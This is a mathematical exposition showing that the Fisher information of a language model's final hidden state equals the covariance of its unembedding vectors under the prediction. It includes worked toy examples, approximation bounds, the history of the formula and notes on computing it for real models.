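# The Fisher information of a language model's final hidden state as the covariance of its unembedding vectors

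## Final hidden states, next-token probabilities and KL divergence

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Nearly all of the model's computation turns the text into one vector, the final hidden state h. A single matrix and a short formula then turn h into probabilities. Researchers who study the internals of models compare these vectors and sometimes alter them to change the output. Both require a measure of how large a change in h is. The Fisher information matrix measures a small change in h by the resulting change in the probabilities. At this last step of a language model, it equals the covariance of the vectors that score the tokens.

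### From hidden state to prediction

The final hidden state is the vector that comes out of the model's last normalization, an operation that rescales the numbers just before the output step. In large models it has thousands of coordinates. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token t, the unembedding vector w_t. The dot product of that row with h, plus a bias b_t in models that have one, is the token's logit:

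z_t = w_t·h + b_t

A logit is a score and can be any real number. The softmax function converts the whole list of logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The list p is the model's prediction at h. Taking logarithms gives log p_t = w_t·h + b_t − A(h), where the log-normalizer A(h) is the log of the denominator. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the same pattern occurs inside the attention mechanism of transformers and in models such as CLIP, which match images with text.

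Adding the same constant c to every logit doesn't change the next-token probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and log(p_t/p_s) = z_t − z_s.

Suppose a toy model has two tokens, "yes" and "no", a state with two coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂), and no biases. Let the unembedding vectors be w_yes = (1, 1) and w_no = (0, 1). The logits are then h₁ + h₂ for "yes" and h₂ for "no". The second coordinate adds equally to both, so changing it, even from 0 to 1,000, has no effect on the prediction. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−h₁)), which is 0.5 when h₁ = 0 and 0.99 when h₁ is about 4.6.

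### Measuring a change of prediction

Let δ be a change of h, so that the state moves from h to h + δ and the prediction from p to some new q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old prediction to the new one is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p_t log(p_t/q_t)

The divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q), where p is the old prediction, q is the new one, and tokens are drawn from p. It is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the next token follows p, KL(p‖q) is the average extra log loss from predicting with q instead of p. Developers train language models to minimize log loss, so the divergence has the same units as the training loss.

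Take the toy model at h₁ = 0 and apply δ = (1, 0). The probability of "yes" goes from 0.5 to 0.731 and that of "no" from 0.5 to 0.269. The divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.731) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.269) = −0.190 + 0.310 = 0.120 nats

In the other direction, from the new prediction to the old, the sum is 0.111. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, although the values in the two directions get closer as the change shrinks. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any token or set of tokens changes by at most the square root of KL/2. Using the divergence from the old prediction to the new, that bound is 0.245 here, and the actual change was 0.231.

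In a context where the model already gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the same δ raises it to 0.9963. The divergence is 0.0037 nats, about a thirty-third of what it was before. δ has length 1 in both cases, and the step (0, 1), also of length 1, has a divergence of exactly zero in every context. The length of a step doesn't determine the divergence because the divergence also depends on the unembedding vectors and the current prediction. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the Euclidean metric on hidden states leaves out the structure that the output distribution imposes.

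Logit differences do not distinguish the two cases either, even though they depend on the unembedding vectors, because the step (1, 0) raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by exactly 1 in both contexts. Park, Nief and colleagues make this objection to judging interventions by logit differences. They start from the premise that two states are close when the probability distributions they produce are close.

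That starting point is reasonable at the final layer because, in a standard transformer, the final hidden state h at a given position feeds only the unembedding matrix. A change in h can therefore affect the model's behaviour only through the prediction at that position. The same argument would fail for a vector in the middle of the network, which also feeds into later layers and later positions.

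However, KL divergence does not depend on what tokens mean. If "large" and "Paris" start out equally probable, moving a given amount of probability from "big" to "large" gives the same divergence as moving it from "big" to "Paris". Someone who cares about meaning may want a measure that distinguishes these cases.

A small divergence between two models' predictions also doesn't guarantee that their hidden states are similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, although no linear map takes the hidden states of one to those of the other. All unembedding vectors have the same length, and the second model reassigns them among the tokens. Each of its hidden states is at the same angle to the favoured token's vector as in the first model.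 As the common length grows, both models become almost certain of the same token and the divergence approaches zero, but the hidden states don't change. The near-certain case of the toy model has the same cause: once one token has nearly all the probability, large differences elsewhere barely change the divergence.

### Metrics and covariances

For small changes there is a simpler object to work with than the full divergence. A metric, in the sense needed here, is a rule that gives the squared length of a small change δ as

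δᵀMδ

where M is a symmetric matrix for which the result is never negative (a positive semidefinite matrix). An expression of this kind is a quadratic form. With M equal to the identity it is ordinary squared length. With M = diag(4, 1), a unit step along the first axis has squared length 4 and a unit step along the second has squared length 1, so the steps of equal length form an ellipse instead of a circle. M may also give some directions length zero, as any faithful measure must do for the second coordinate of the toy model.

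M may vary from point to point. Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, illustrates this with the normal distribution, whose parameters are a mean and a standard deviation. Around each setting of the parameters, he plots the oval of settings at a fixed small KL divergence from it. The ovals are larger where the standard deviation is larger, because the same shift in the parameters changes the distribution less there. For example, shifting the mean by one unit gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.005 nats when it is 10.

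The matrices that compete for the role of M on hidden states are covariances. Give each token a weight q_t, with the weights adding up to one, and let m be the weighted mean of the unembedding vectors. Their covariance under those weights is

Σ_t q_t (w_t − m)(w_t − m)ᵀ

The covariance matrix describes how widely the unembedding vectors spread around their mean in each direction. When it is used as a metric, the squared length of a change δ in the hidden state is δᵀ(covariance)δ. Since δ moves the logit of token t by w_t·δ, this squared length is the variance of the logit changes across tokens under the chosen weights. If δ moves every logit equally, the variance is zero and the prediction does not change.

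The variance of the logit changes depends on how the tokens are weighted. In the toy model, the step (1, 0) changes one logit by 1 and the other by 0. Weighting the two tokens equally gives a variance of 0.25 in every context. Weighting them by their predicted probabilities gives 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.0099 when "yes" has probability 0.99.

### Why ordinary length is arbitrary

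It is tempting to keep ordinary length as a neutral default. The trouble is that the model's predictions do not determine it. Take any invertible matrix B, replace every state h by Bh, and replace every unembedding vector w_t by B⁻ᵀw_t, where B⁻ᵀ is the inverse of B transposed. Every logit keeps its value:

(B⁻ᵀw_t)·(Bh) = w_tᵀB⁻¹Bh = w_t·h

The two models give identical probabilities on every text, but the lengths and angles of their vectors differ. In the toy model, let B send (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ + h₂, h₂). The unembedding vectors become (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", and their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, falls from 0.71 to 0. The step that has no effect on the prediction grows in length from 1 to 1.41, and its angle to the step that changes the prediction falls from 90 to 45 degrees.

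*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this freedom to argue that training does not determine an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so this change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. The paper also notes that adding the same vector to every w_t shifts all logits equally, so only the differences between unembedding vectors affect the prediction.

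Nielsen and colleagues prove that if a model meets a diversity condition, and another model with hidden states of the same dimension makes the same predictions on every input, then some invertible matrix maps the hidden states of one to those of the other, and its inverse transpose does the same for the unembedding vectors. The condition is that the hidden states, measured from one reference state, span the whole space, and that the unembedding vectors do the same when measured from that of one reference token. They consider the condition easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates, though having more tokens than coordinates only makes the condition possible and does not guarantee it. *All or None* (2024) treats models that fail the condition, or whose hidden states differ in dimension, and finds a looser equivalence between them.

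Ordinary length in a trained model's coordinates might still carry some meaning, because the effects of the optimizer, the penalties on large weights and the normalization layers depend on the choice of coordinates. Whether it does is an empirical question. But the coordinates remain partly arbitrary in ordinary architectures. The last normalization usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and if the model does not share its unembedding matrix with its input layer, one can move those gains into the unembedding matrix without changing any prediction. This move changes the lengths and cosines that a researcher would measure.

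The change of coordinates also shows that h and w_t are different kinds of vector, because hidden states and changes to them transform by B, while unembedding vectors transform by B⁻ᵀ. Probes, the vectors whose dot product with h scores how strongly a concept is present, also transform by B⁻ᵀ. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that although both kinds are stored as lists of d numbers, converting one into the other requires extra structure, such as a metric. Adding a probe directly to a hidden state, a common way to steer a model, implicitly uses ordinary Euclidean length as that structure.

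A metric gives the same squared lengths in any coordinates if its matrix changes from M to B⁻ᵀMB⁻¹ when hidden states are multiplied by B. The new matrix then assigns Bδ the squared length that the old one assigned δ. Ordinary length does not meet this condition, since its matrix is the identity before and after. A covariance of unembedding vectors changes in the required way because the vectors are multiplied by B⁻ᵀ. Adding a common vector to every w_t leaves the covariance unchanged, since the mean moves by the same vector. Both properties hold for any covariance weights that do not depend on the coordinates.

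The coordinate test rules out ordinary length, but the Fisher matrix F(h) and the vocabulary covariance C both pass it. F(h) weights tokens by the current prediction, while C weights every token equally and underlies the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) notes that every metric transforms correctly under a smooth change of coordinates, so choosing between F(h) and C requires another criterion.

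Chentsov's theorem shows that, up to an overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only metric on probability distributions that is unchanged whenever an outcome is split into several in fixed proportions. For instance, someone could toss a coin after every "yes" and record "yes, heads" or "yes, tails". The coin adds no information about the original prediction, so the distance between two predictions should stay the same. The Fisher–Rao metric gives a small change u of the probabilities the squared length Σ_t u_t²/p_t, and half of that squared length approximates the KL divergence. The theorem is about distributions, so it applies to hidden states only if a change of h is measured by its effect on the prediction. A researcher who wants a metric for another purpose, such as making unrelated concepts perpendicular, need not measure it that way.

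No fixed quadratic form can correctly measure the effect of a change in h in every context. In the toy model, the same step has 33 times as large an effect in one context as in another, but a fixed matrix would assign it the same size in both. Grosse observes that in general no choice of parameters turns all the ovals of equal divergence into circles of one size. A fixed matrix is still convenient, because it can be computed once from the weights and makes vectors from different texts comparable.

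## Deriving the covariance form of the KL divergence

The log-probability of token t is w_t·h + b_t − A(h), where the log-normalizer A(h) is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Only A is nonlinear in h, so the KL divergence between the predictions at two hidden states depends on how A curves between them. The second derivative of A measures that curvature and equals the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction.

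### From the divergence to the log-normalizer

Let p be the prediction at h and q the prediction at h + δ. For each token t,

log p_t − log q_t = A(h + δ) − A(h) − w_t·δ

The biases cancel because they are the same at both states. The KL divergence is the average of this difference over tokens sampled from p. The terms in A are the same for every token, so averaging only replaces w_t with the mean unembedding vector w̄ = Σ_t p_t w_t:

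KL(p‖q) = A(h + δ) − A(h) − δᵀw̄

This equation is exact for a step of any size. The mean w̄ is also the gradient of A, as differentiating the log of the sum shows:

∇A(h) = Σ_t exp(z_t) w_t / Σ_s exp(z_s) = Σ_t p_t w_t = w̄

So the divergence is the height of A at h + δ above the tangent plane to A at h. Park and colleagues point out that this makes it a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent plane. The divergence from q back to p uses the tangent plane at h + δ instead, so the two directions usually give different values.

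We can check the formula on the "yes" and "no" model, whose log-normalizer is h₂ + log(1 + exp(h₁)). The gradient of the log-normalizer at h₁ = 0 is (0.5, 1), so for the step (1, 0) the formula gives a KL divergence of log(1 + e) − log 2 − 0.5 = 0.120 nats. Summing directly over the two tokens gives the same value.

### The second derivative

Differentiating log p_t = w_t·h + b_t − A(h) gives w_t − w̄, so the gradient of p_t itself is p_t(w_t − w̄). The second derivative of A is the derivative of w̄ = Σ_t p_t w_t:

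∇²A(h) = Σ_t p_t w_t(w_t − w̄)ᵀ = Σ_t p_t w_t w_tᵀ − w̄w̄ᵀ = Σ_t p_t (w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ

The last expression is the Fisher matrix F(h), the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the prediction. If W is the unembedding matrix, then

F(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

The matrix in the middle is the Fisher matrix for the logits, with one row and one column for each token. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proves that its diagonal entries are p_t(1 − p_t) and its off-diagonal entries are −p_t p_s. A step δ in the hidden state changes the logits by Wδ, so multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and W on the right converts a measure of logit changes into a measure of hidden-state changes.

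The second-order Taylor expansion of A is

A(h + δ) ≈ A(h) + δᵀw̄ + ½ δᵀF(h)δ

Substituting it into the exact equation cancels the first two terms and leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀF(h)δ

The first-order term vanishes because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. Grosse stresses that KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) have the same second derivative where the two distributions agree. The same quadratic form therefore also approximates KL(q‖p).

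F(h) is also the curvature of the training loss as a function of h. If the next token is t, the log loss is A(h) − w_t·h − b_t. Only A contributes to its second derivative, so the curvature is F(h) whichever token comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) derives the covariance formula in this setting. It starts from the expected loss under an arbitrary true next-token distribution q*, which drops out after the second differentiation. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for logits, where the gradient is p − q and the second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ.

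### The score and its outer product

Statistics textbooks usually define Fisher information without mentioning KL divergence. They start from the score, the gradient of the log-probability of an outcome with respect to the parameters. Here the parameter is h and the outcome is a token, so the score is w_t − w̄. Its average under p is zero. Its expected outer product is

Σ_t p_t (w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ = F(h)

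The textbook definition and the second derivative of the KL divergence thus give the same matrix.

The expectation must be taken over the model's own predicted distribution. Using only the token that actually came next gives a single outer product, a rank-one matrix that assigns length zero to every direction perpendicular to one vector. Averaging such matrices over many texts gives a different result from averaging F(h), unless the model's predictions match the true frequencies. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, tested the effect of this substitution by training a small network to reproduce 16 random binary strings of length 100. With Fisher matrices computed by expectation for each unit, the loss fell to between 0.3 and 1.5 bits per string. With outer products from the observed targets alone, it stayed at about 25 to 28 bits. The metrics in this experiment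 are on the network's weights instead of its hidden states, and Ollivier suspects that the quality of the approximation depends strongly on the number of outputs, which is in the tens of thousands for a language model.

### Logit changes and pairs of tokens

Let x_t = w_t·δ be the change in the logit of token t, and let x̄ be its average under p. Then

δᵀF(h)δ = Σ_t p_t (x_t − x̄)²

and the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes. For the step (1, 0) in the "yes" and "no" model at h₁ = 0, the variance of 0.25 gives 0.125 nats, against the exact 0.120.

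The variance is also a sum over pairs of tokens. If two tokens t and s are sampled independently from p, the expected value of (x_t − x_s)² is twice the variance, and each pair of distinct tokens occurs in two orders. Hence

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ_{t<s} p_t p_s (x_t − x_s)²

where the sum includes each pair once. The difference x_t − x_s is the change in the log-odds log(p_t/p_s). A change in the relative odds of two tokens therefore counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each have weight 0.25, while two tokens with probability 0.01 each have weight 0.0001. A rare token affects the total mostly through its odds against probable tokens.

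### Four tokens in two contexts

Consider a model with four tokens, three coordinates and no biases:

| Token | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0, 1) |
| coffee | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Monday | (0, 2, −1) |
| Friday | (0, −2, −1) |

The first coordinate of h favours tea over coffee, the second favours Monday over Friday, and the third favours drinks over days. At h = (0, 0, 1.946), a state that might follow "Would you like a cup of", the two drinks have logit 1.946 and the two days −1.946. The difference of 3.892 is log 49, so the prediction is 0.49 for each drink and 0.01 for each day. The mean unembedding vector is (0, 0, 0.96), and

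F = diag(0.98, 0.08, 0.0784)

At h = (0, 0, −1.946), a state that might follow "The meeting is on", the probabilities swap. Each day now has 0.49 and each drink 0.01, and

F = diag(0.02, 3.92, 0.0784)

The entry for the first axis is the variance of 1, −1, 0 and 0 under the prediction, which equals the combined probability of the drinks. It falls from 0.98 in the first context to 0.02 in the second, a factor of 49. The entry for the second axis is four times the combined probability of the days, so it rises by the same factor. The third entry depends only on how the probability divides between drinks and days, and swapping 0.98 and 0.02 leaves it unchanged.

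The pair formula splits each of these numbers into contributions from pairs of tokens. In the first context, a unit step along the first axis changes the log-odds of tea against coffee by 2, so that pair contributes 0.49 × 0.49 × 4 = 0.9604 of the total 0.98. A unit step along the second axis changes the log-odds of Monday against Friday by 4, but both are improbable, so that pair contributes only 0.0016 of the total 0.08. The remaining 0.0784 comes from the four pairs of one drink and one day.

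### How far the approximation holds

We can use the closed formula for the exact divergence to see how the approximation fails in the first context. The table compares the exact and approximate divergences for three steps, and gives the Fisher matrix entry for the axis of each step before and after the step.

| Step | Entry of F before and after | ½ δᵀF(h)δ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 along the first axis | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.0196 | 0.0195 |
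| 2 along the first axis | 0.98, 0.075 | 1.96 | 1.31 |
| 2 along the second axis | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The small step agrees to within one per cent. The large step along the first axis has a smaller effect than the quadratic form predicts, and the large step along the second axis has a larger one. The reason is that the Fisher matrix changes during the step. Let V(s) be the variance of the logit changes under the prediction at h + sδ, as s goes from 0 to 1. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder gives the exact divergence as

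KL(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) V(s) ds

The quadratic approximation replaces V(s) with its starting value V(0). Along the first axis, the step raises the probability of tea from 0.49 to 0.98. This leaves less uncertainty about the drink, so the variance falls along the way and the approximation is too high. Along the second axis, the step raises the probability of Monday from 0.01 to 0.36. This creates uncertainty between Monday and the drinks, so the variance rises and the approximation is too low.

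A series expansion makes this precise for moderate steps. The change in the log-normalizer can be written as

A(h + δ) − A(h) = log Σ_t p_t exp(x_t)

The right-hand side is the cumulant generating function of the logit changes, evaluated at 1. Its Taylor coefficients define the cumulants of a random quantity. The first cumulant κ₁ is the mean and the second, κ₂, is the variance. The third, κ₃, is the average of (x_t − x̄)³ and measures skew. The fourth, κ₄, is the average of (x_t − x̄)⁴ minus three times the squared variance. Subtracting the mean x̄ = δᵀw̄ leaves

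KL(p‖q) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 + …

For the reversed divergence, let K(s) be the generating function at s, so that K(s) = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 + … The tangent formula with the roles of p and q exchanged gives KL(q‖p) = K′(1) − K(1). The third cumulant has coefficient 1/2 in K′(1) and 1/6 in K(1), which leaves 1/3. The fourth has 1/6 and 1/24, which leaves 1/8:

KL(q‖p) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + κ₄/8 + …

The third cumulant makes the divergence depend on the sign of the step, whereas δᵀF(h)δ is the same for δ and −δ. On the third axis of the four-token model, in the first context, κ₃ is −0.15 for a unit step towards the drinks. For a step of 0.5 in either direction, the quadratic estimate is 0.0098 nats. The exact divergence is 0.0073 nats towards the drinks, which are already probable, and 0.0138 nats towards the days. Including the κ₃/6 term changes the estimates to 0.0067 and 0.0129 nats, respectively.

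Along the first two axes, positive and negative logit changes of the same size have equal probability, so κ₃ is zero and the leading error is κ₄/24. For a step of length ε in the first context, κ₄ is −1.90ε⁴ along the first axis, where two nearly equal outcomes share most of the probability, and +0.30ε⁴ along the second, where rare tokens have large logit changes. Additional terms are useful only while the step is small. At ε = 0.2 along the first axis, the correction is −0.00013, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the second-order estimate of 0.0196 and the true divergence of 0.0195. At ε = 2, the correction is −1.27, and adding it gives 0.69, while the true value is 1.31.

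Bounds that hold for every step follow from the same integral. Let R be the range of the logit changes, the largest x_t minus the smallest. The derivative of V(s) is the third cumulant at that point of the path. No logit change is further than R from the mean, so the third cumulant is at most R times the variance in absolute value. The variance can therefore grow or shrink at most exponentially with rate R:

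V(0) exp(−Rs) ≤ V(s) ≤ V(0) exp(Rs)

Integrating against 1 − s gives

Var · (e^(−R) + R − 1)/R² ≤ KL(p‖q) ≤ Var · (e^R − R − 1)/R²

where Var = V(0) = δᵀF(h)δ. The technique comes from work on logistic regression, the two-outcome case of the softmax. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) bounds the third derivative by a multiple of the second. It observes that the resulting bound on the Taylor remainder is still good away from zero, which an ordinary Taylor expansion does not provide. *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso* (2012) writes out both inequalities for the logistic model, with the largest absolute change in the function being fitted in place of R.

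When R is small, both bounds are close to Var/2, and the relative error of the quadratic form is at most about R/3. The exact divergence is within 3.5 per cent of the quadratic form for R = 0.1 and within 11 per cent for R = 0.3. At R = 1 it may be as much as 26 per cent below or 44 per cent above. A user can therefore judge whether a step δ is small by computing its logit changes, without needing the length of δ.

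The bounds become loose for large steps. The step of 2 along the second axis has R = 8, and the bounds are 0.035 and 14.9 for a true value of 0.42. One reason is that R does not depend on the tokens' probabilities, so a single very improbable token with a large logit change can determine it. A second upper bound helps here. Quantities within a range R have variance at most R²/4 under any weights, so V(s) never exceeds R²/4 and the divergence never exceeds R²/8. This gives 8 nats for the same step and 2 nats for the step of 2 along the first axis, fairly close to the exact 1.31.

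Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, restricts second-order expansions of the KL divergence to predictions in which every token has positive probability, and adds a minimum probability when some tokens come close to zero. The softmax of finite logits always gives every token positive probability. The minimum matters for an expansion in the probabilities, where a small change can multiply a tiny probability many times. An expansion in h doesn't need it, because R limits the change in every log-probability. For example, a token with probability 10⁻¹² causes no difficulty if its logit changes by only 0.1 relative to the others.

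### Properties of the Fisher matrix

A direction δ has length zero under F(h) exactly when it changes every logit by the same amount, because every token has positive probability and any difference between the logit changes would give positive variance. This condition depends only on the unembedding vectors, so the null directions are the same in every context. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* gives the corresponding fact for logits, that diag(p) − ppᵀ sends the all-ones vector to zero. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* deduces that the rank of F(h) is at most the number of coordinates or one less than the number of tokens, whichever is smaller. F(h) has rank three in the four-token model, which reaches this limit, and rank one in the "yes" and "no" model. In a trained model, many directions may have positive lengths too small for ordinary computer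 arithmetic to distinguish from zero.

All lengths shrink as the prediction becomes certain. Suppose the most probable token k has probability 1 − ε. The variance of the logit changes is at most their mean squared difference from x_k, which gives

δᵀF(h)δ ≤ Σ_{t≠k} p_t (x_t − x_k)² ≤ εR²

For a fixed step, the quadratic form is thus at most a constant times the total probability of the other tokens. In the four-token model, moving from the first context to h = (5, 0, 1.946) raises the probability of tea to 0.9997 and lowers the diagonal entries of F to 0.0005, 0.0011 and 0.0011.

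The quadratic form can also be most misleading about large steps when the starting state is near-certain. From h = (5, 0, 1.946), a step of −10 along the first axis swaps the probabilities of tea and coffee, making coffee almost certain. The quadratic form gives 0.023 nats for this step, while the exact divergence is 10.0 nats. The Fisher matrix at the starting point is accurate for small steps, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the prediction becomes further along. Computing the new prediction directly is a better way to find the effect of a large intervention.

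There is also an upper limit that holds in every context:

F(h) ⪯ ½‖W‖² I

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ⪯ means that the squared length on the left is never larger than the one on the right. To prove the bound, let a and b be the largest and smallest of the logit changes Wδ. Their variance is at most (a − b)²/4, which is at most (a² + b²)/2, and this is at most half the sum of squares of all the logit changes. That sum is at most ‖W‖²‖δ‖². Since the bound holds at every point along a step, the exact divergence is at most ¼‖W‖²‖δ‖² for steps of any size. In the four-token model ‖W‖² is 8, so a unit step in any direction has a squared length of at most 4, and the second context reaches 3.92. The bound may be far less tight for a real vocabulary, because ‖W‖ adds up contributions from all tokens while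 the prediction concentrates on a few. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every row before computing ‖W‖ never raises the bound and often lowers it, without affecting F(h).

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* uses a related upper limit on the variance of the logit changes, the largest squared change. Adding a constant to every logit change doesn't affect the variance, so we can shift them so that the largest is R/2 and the smallest is −R/2. The largest squared change is then R²/4, the same limit that gave the R²/8 bound on the divergence.

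Because F(h) is a covariance of unembedding vectors, the squared lengths it gives do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and neither does the approximation to the KL divergence, but its eigenvalues and eigenvectors do. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the eigenvectors as the directions in which small perturbations change the prediction most. That description depends on the coordinates because it compares steps of equal Euclidean length. In the first context of the four-token model, the second axis has an eigenvalue of 0.08 and the third has 0.0784. If we double the second coordinate of h and halve the second coordinate of each unembedding vector, the model makes the same predictions, but the second axis's eigenvalue falls to 0.02, below that of the third.

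Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to a matrix so that it can be inverted, also breaks the invariance, because the identity does not transform as F does. Ollivier observed this when training two versions of a network that differed only in their activation function. Without damping, they would have followed the same path, but with it they began to diverge after about a dozen iterations, although their overall performance stayed the same. Damping may therefore do little harm in practice, but results that depend on its exact size also depend on the coordinates.

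If A were a quadratic function of h, its second derivative, the Fisher matrix, would be the same in all contexts. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* shows that A is close to quadratic when the unembedding vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the vocabulary is large, and the logits have bounded variance across the vocabulary. The second derivative of that quadratic is the covariance of the normal distribution, which the vocabulary covariance C estimates. If A were exactly quadratic, w̄ would also be a linear function of h plus a constant. The paper reports that, for the smallest GPT-2 model, linear classifiers perform about equally well with w̄ or h as input, which is consistent with this relation but does not establish it.

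The condition on the logits excludes confident predictions. With 50,000 tokens and normally distributed logits of variance one, the most probable token would typically have a probability of about 0.001. The lemma's error term also grows exponentially with the variance of the logits. A constant Fisher matrix is therefore plausible only where the prediction spreads probability over a large part of the vocabulary. The four-token model is far from that case, and its two matrices are very different.

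### History of the formula

Statisticians knew the general result long before language models. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalizing term. The first two derivatives of the log-normalizer are the mean and covariance of the vectors that multiply the parameters, and the covariance is the Fisher information. In a language model, the hidden state is the parameter vector and the unembedding vectors multiply it. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) describes these facts as well known, with references going back to 1978, and applies them to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. It gives each word a base weight, which plays the same role as exp(b_t) in a model with biases.

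Ollivier (2015, first circulated in 2013) gives the formula in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* for recurrent networks that, much like modern language models, predict the next symbol in a sequence by applying a softmax to a linear function of their hidden activities. He shows that twice the KL divergence is, to second order, the variance of the logit changes. For a change in one hidden unit, the squared length is the variance of that unit's output weights under the prediction, which is a diagonal entry of F(h). The other entries follow from the same equation when several units change at once. Ollivier needed only the diagonal entries because his training method treats the units separately to save computation.

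*Natural Alpha Embeddings* (Volpi and Malagò, 2019) applied the geometry of exponential families to word embeddings such as Word2Vec and GloVe by representing words as directions of change in a space of probability distributions. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) then stated the full covariance matrix for language models. The paper uses the matrix to bound how fast the gradient of the loss can change, as a step in proving that a model with low training loss is also useful for classification.

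More recent papers treat the matrix as a metric on hidden states. Zhang obtains it by pulling back the Fisher–Rao metric. This operation, which Zhang describes as well established, gives a change in h the squared length of the resulting change in the prediction. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* proves F(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W from the score and presents its use as a metric on language models' hidden states as new, to its author's knowledge. Given the earlier work, that claim is hard to sustain for either the formula or the metric, but this doesn't affect the paper's results about the limits of a finite vocabulary.

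Other papers from 2026 build on the formula. Park and colleagues develop the Bregman form to study probes and steering. *FishBack* extends the metric to earlier layers. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier one, the metric JᵀF(h)J gives the squared length of a small change in the earlier state. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* averages the score's outer product over many texts to obtain one matrix for a whole layer.

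## Computing and checking the matrix on a real model

The formula F(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W takes one line of code, but it is harder to match h, W and p to what a particular model does between its last layer and its probabilities. A mismatch still produces a symmetric matrix with plausible values, so it can go unnoticed until someone compares the matrix with exact KL divergences.

### Choosing the hidden state

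The last transformer block outputs a vector r. The final normalization divides r by a scale s and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, the scale is

s = √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

where d is the number of coordinates and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia models use, subtracts the average coordinate from r before dividing, and adds a learned vector at the end.

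Let u be the vector after the division but before the gains g. Either u or g∘u can serve as h, where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If h = g∘u, then W is the stored unembedding matrix W_out. If h = u, then W is W_out diag(g), which folds the gains into the unembedding vectors. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) folds them in, which leaves all the learned weights in one matrix. Both choices give the same squared lengths, provided each h is used with its own W. Some models, such as Gemma 2, store each gain minus one, so for them g is the stored vector plus one in every coordinate.

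The vector that LayerNorm adds at the end contributes a constant to each token's logit, so it is included in the bias vector b. The biases don't affect the logit change w_t·δ, but they do affect p, so a useful first test is whether Wu + b reproduces the model's logits up to rounding.

F(h) also assigns lengths to changes that no text can produce. Under LayerNorm, the coordinates of u always add up to zero, so u never moves along the vector of all ones. Xu removes that direction from the matrix. Under RMSNorm, the length of u always stays close to √d. A researcher who edits u directly can still move it along the vector of all ones or change its length substantially, and F(h) assigns the correct lengths to these changes.

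Changes to r, the state before normalization, need a different matrix. Under RMSNorm, the derivative of u with respect to r is

J = (1/s)(I − uuᵀ/d)

and the metric on changes of r is JᵀFJ. The subtraction of uuᵀ/d is there because lengthening r also raises s. If r grows by a small fraction a, u grows only by the fraction aε/s², so a pure rescaling of r costs almost nothing. Rescaling u, by contrast, multiplies w_t·u for every token. In a model without biases, this has the same effect as changing the temperature. In the first context of the four-token model, the logits have variance 0.297 under the prediction, so lengthening h by ten per cent costs about 0.0015 nats. LayerNorm has two directions of zero cost, as *FishBack* notes: the centred state and the vector of all ones.

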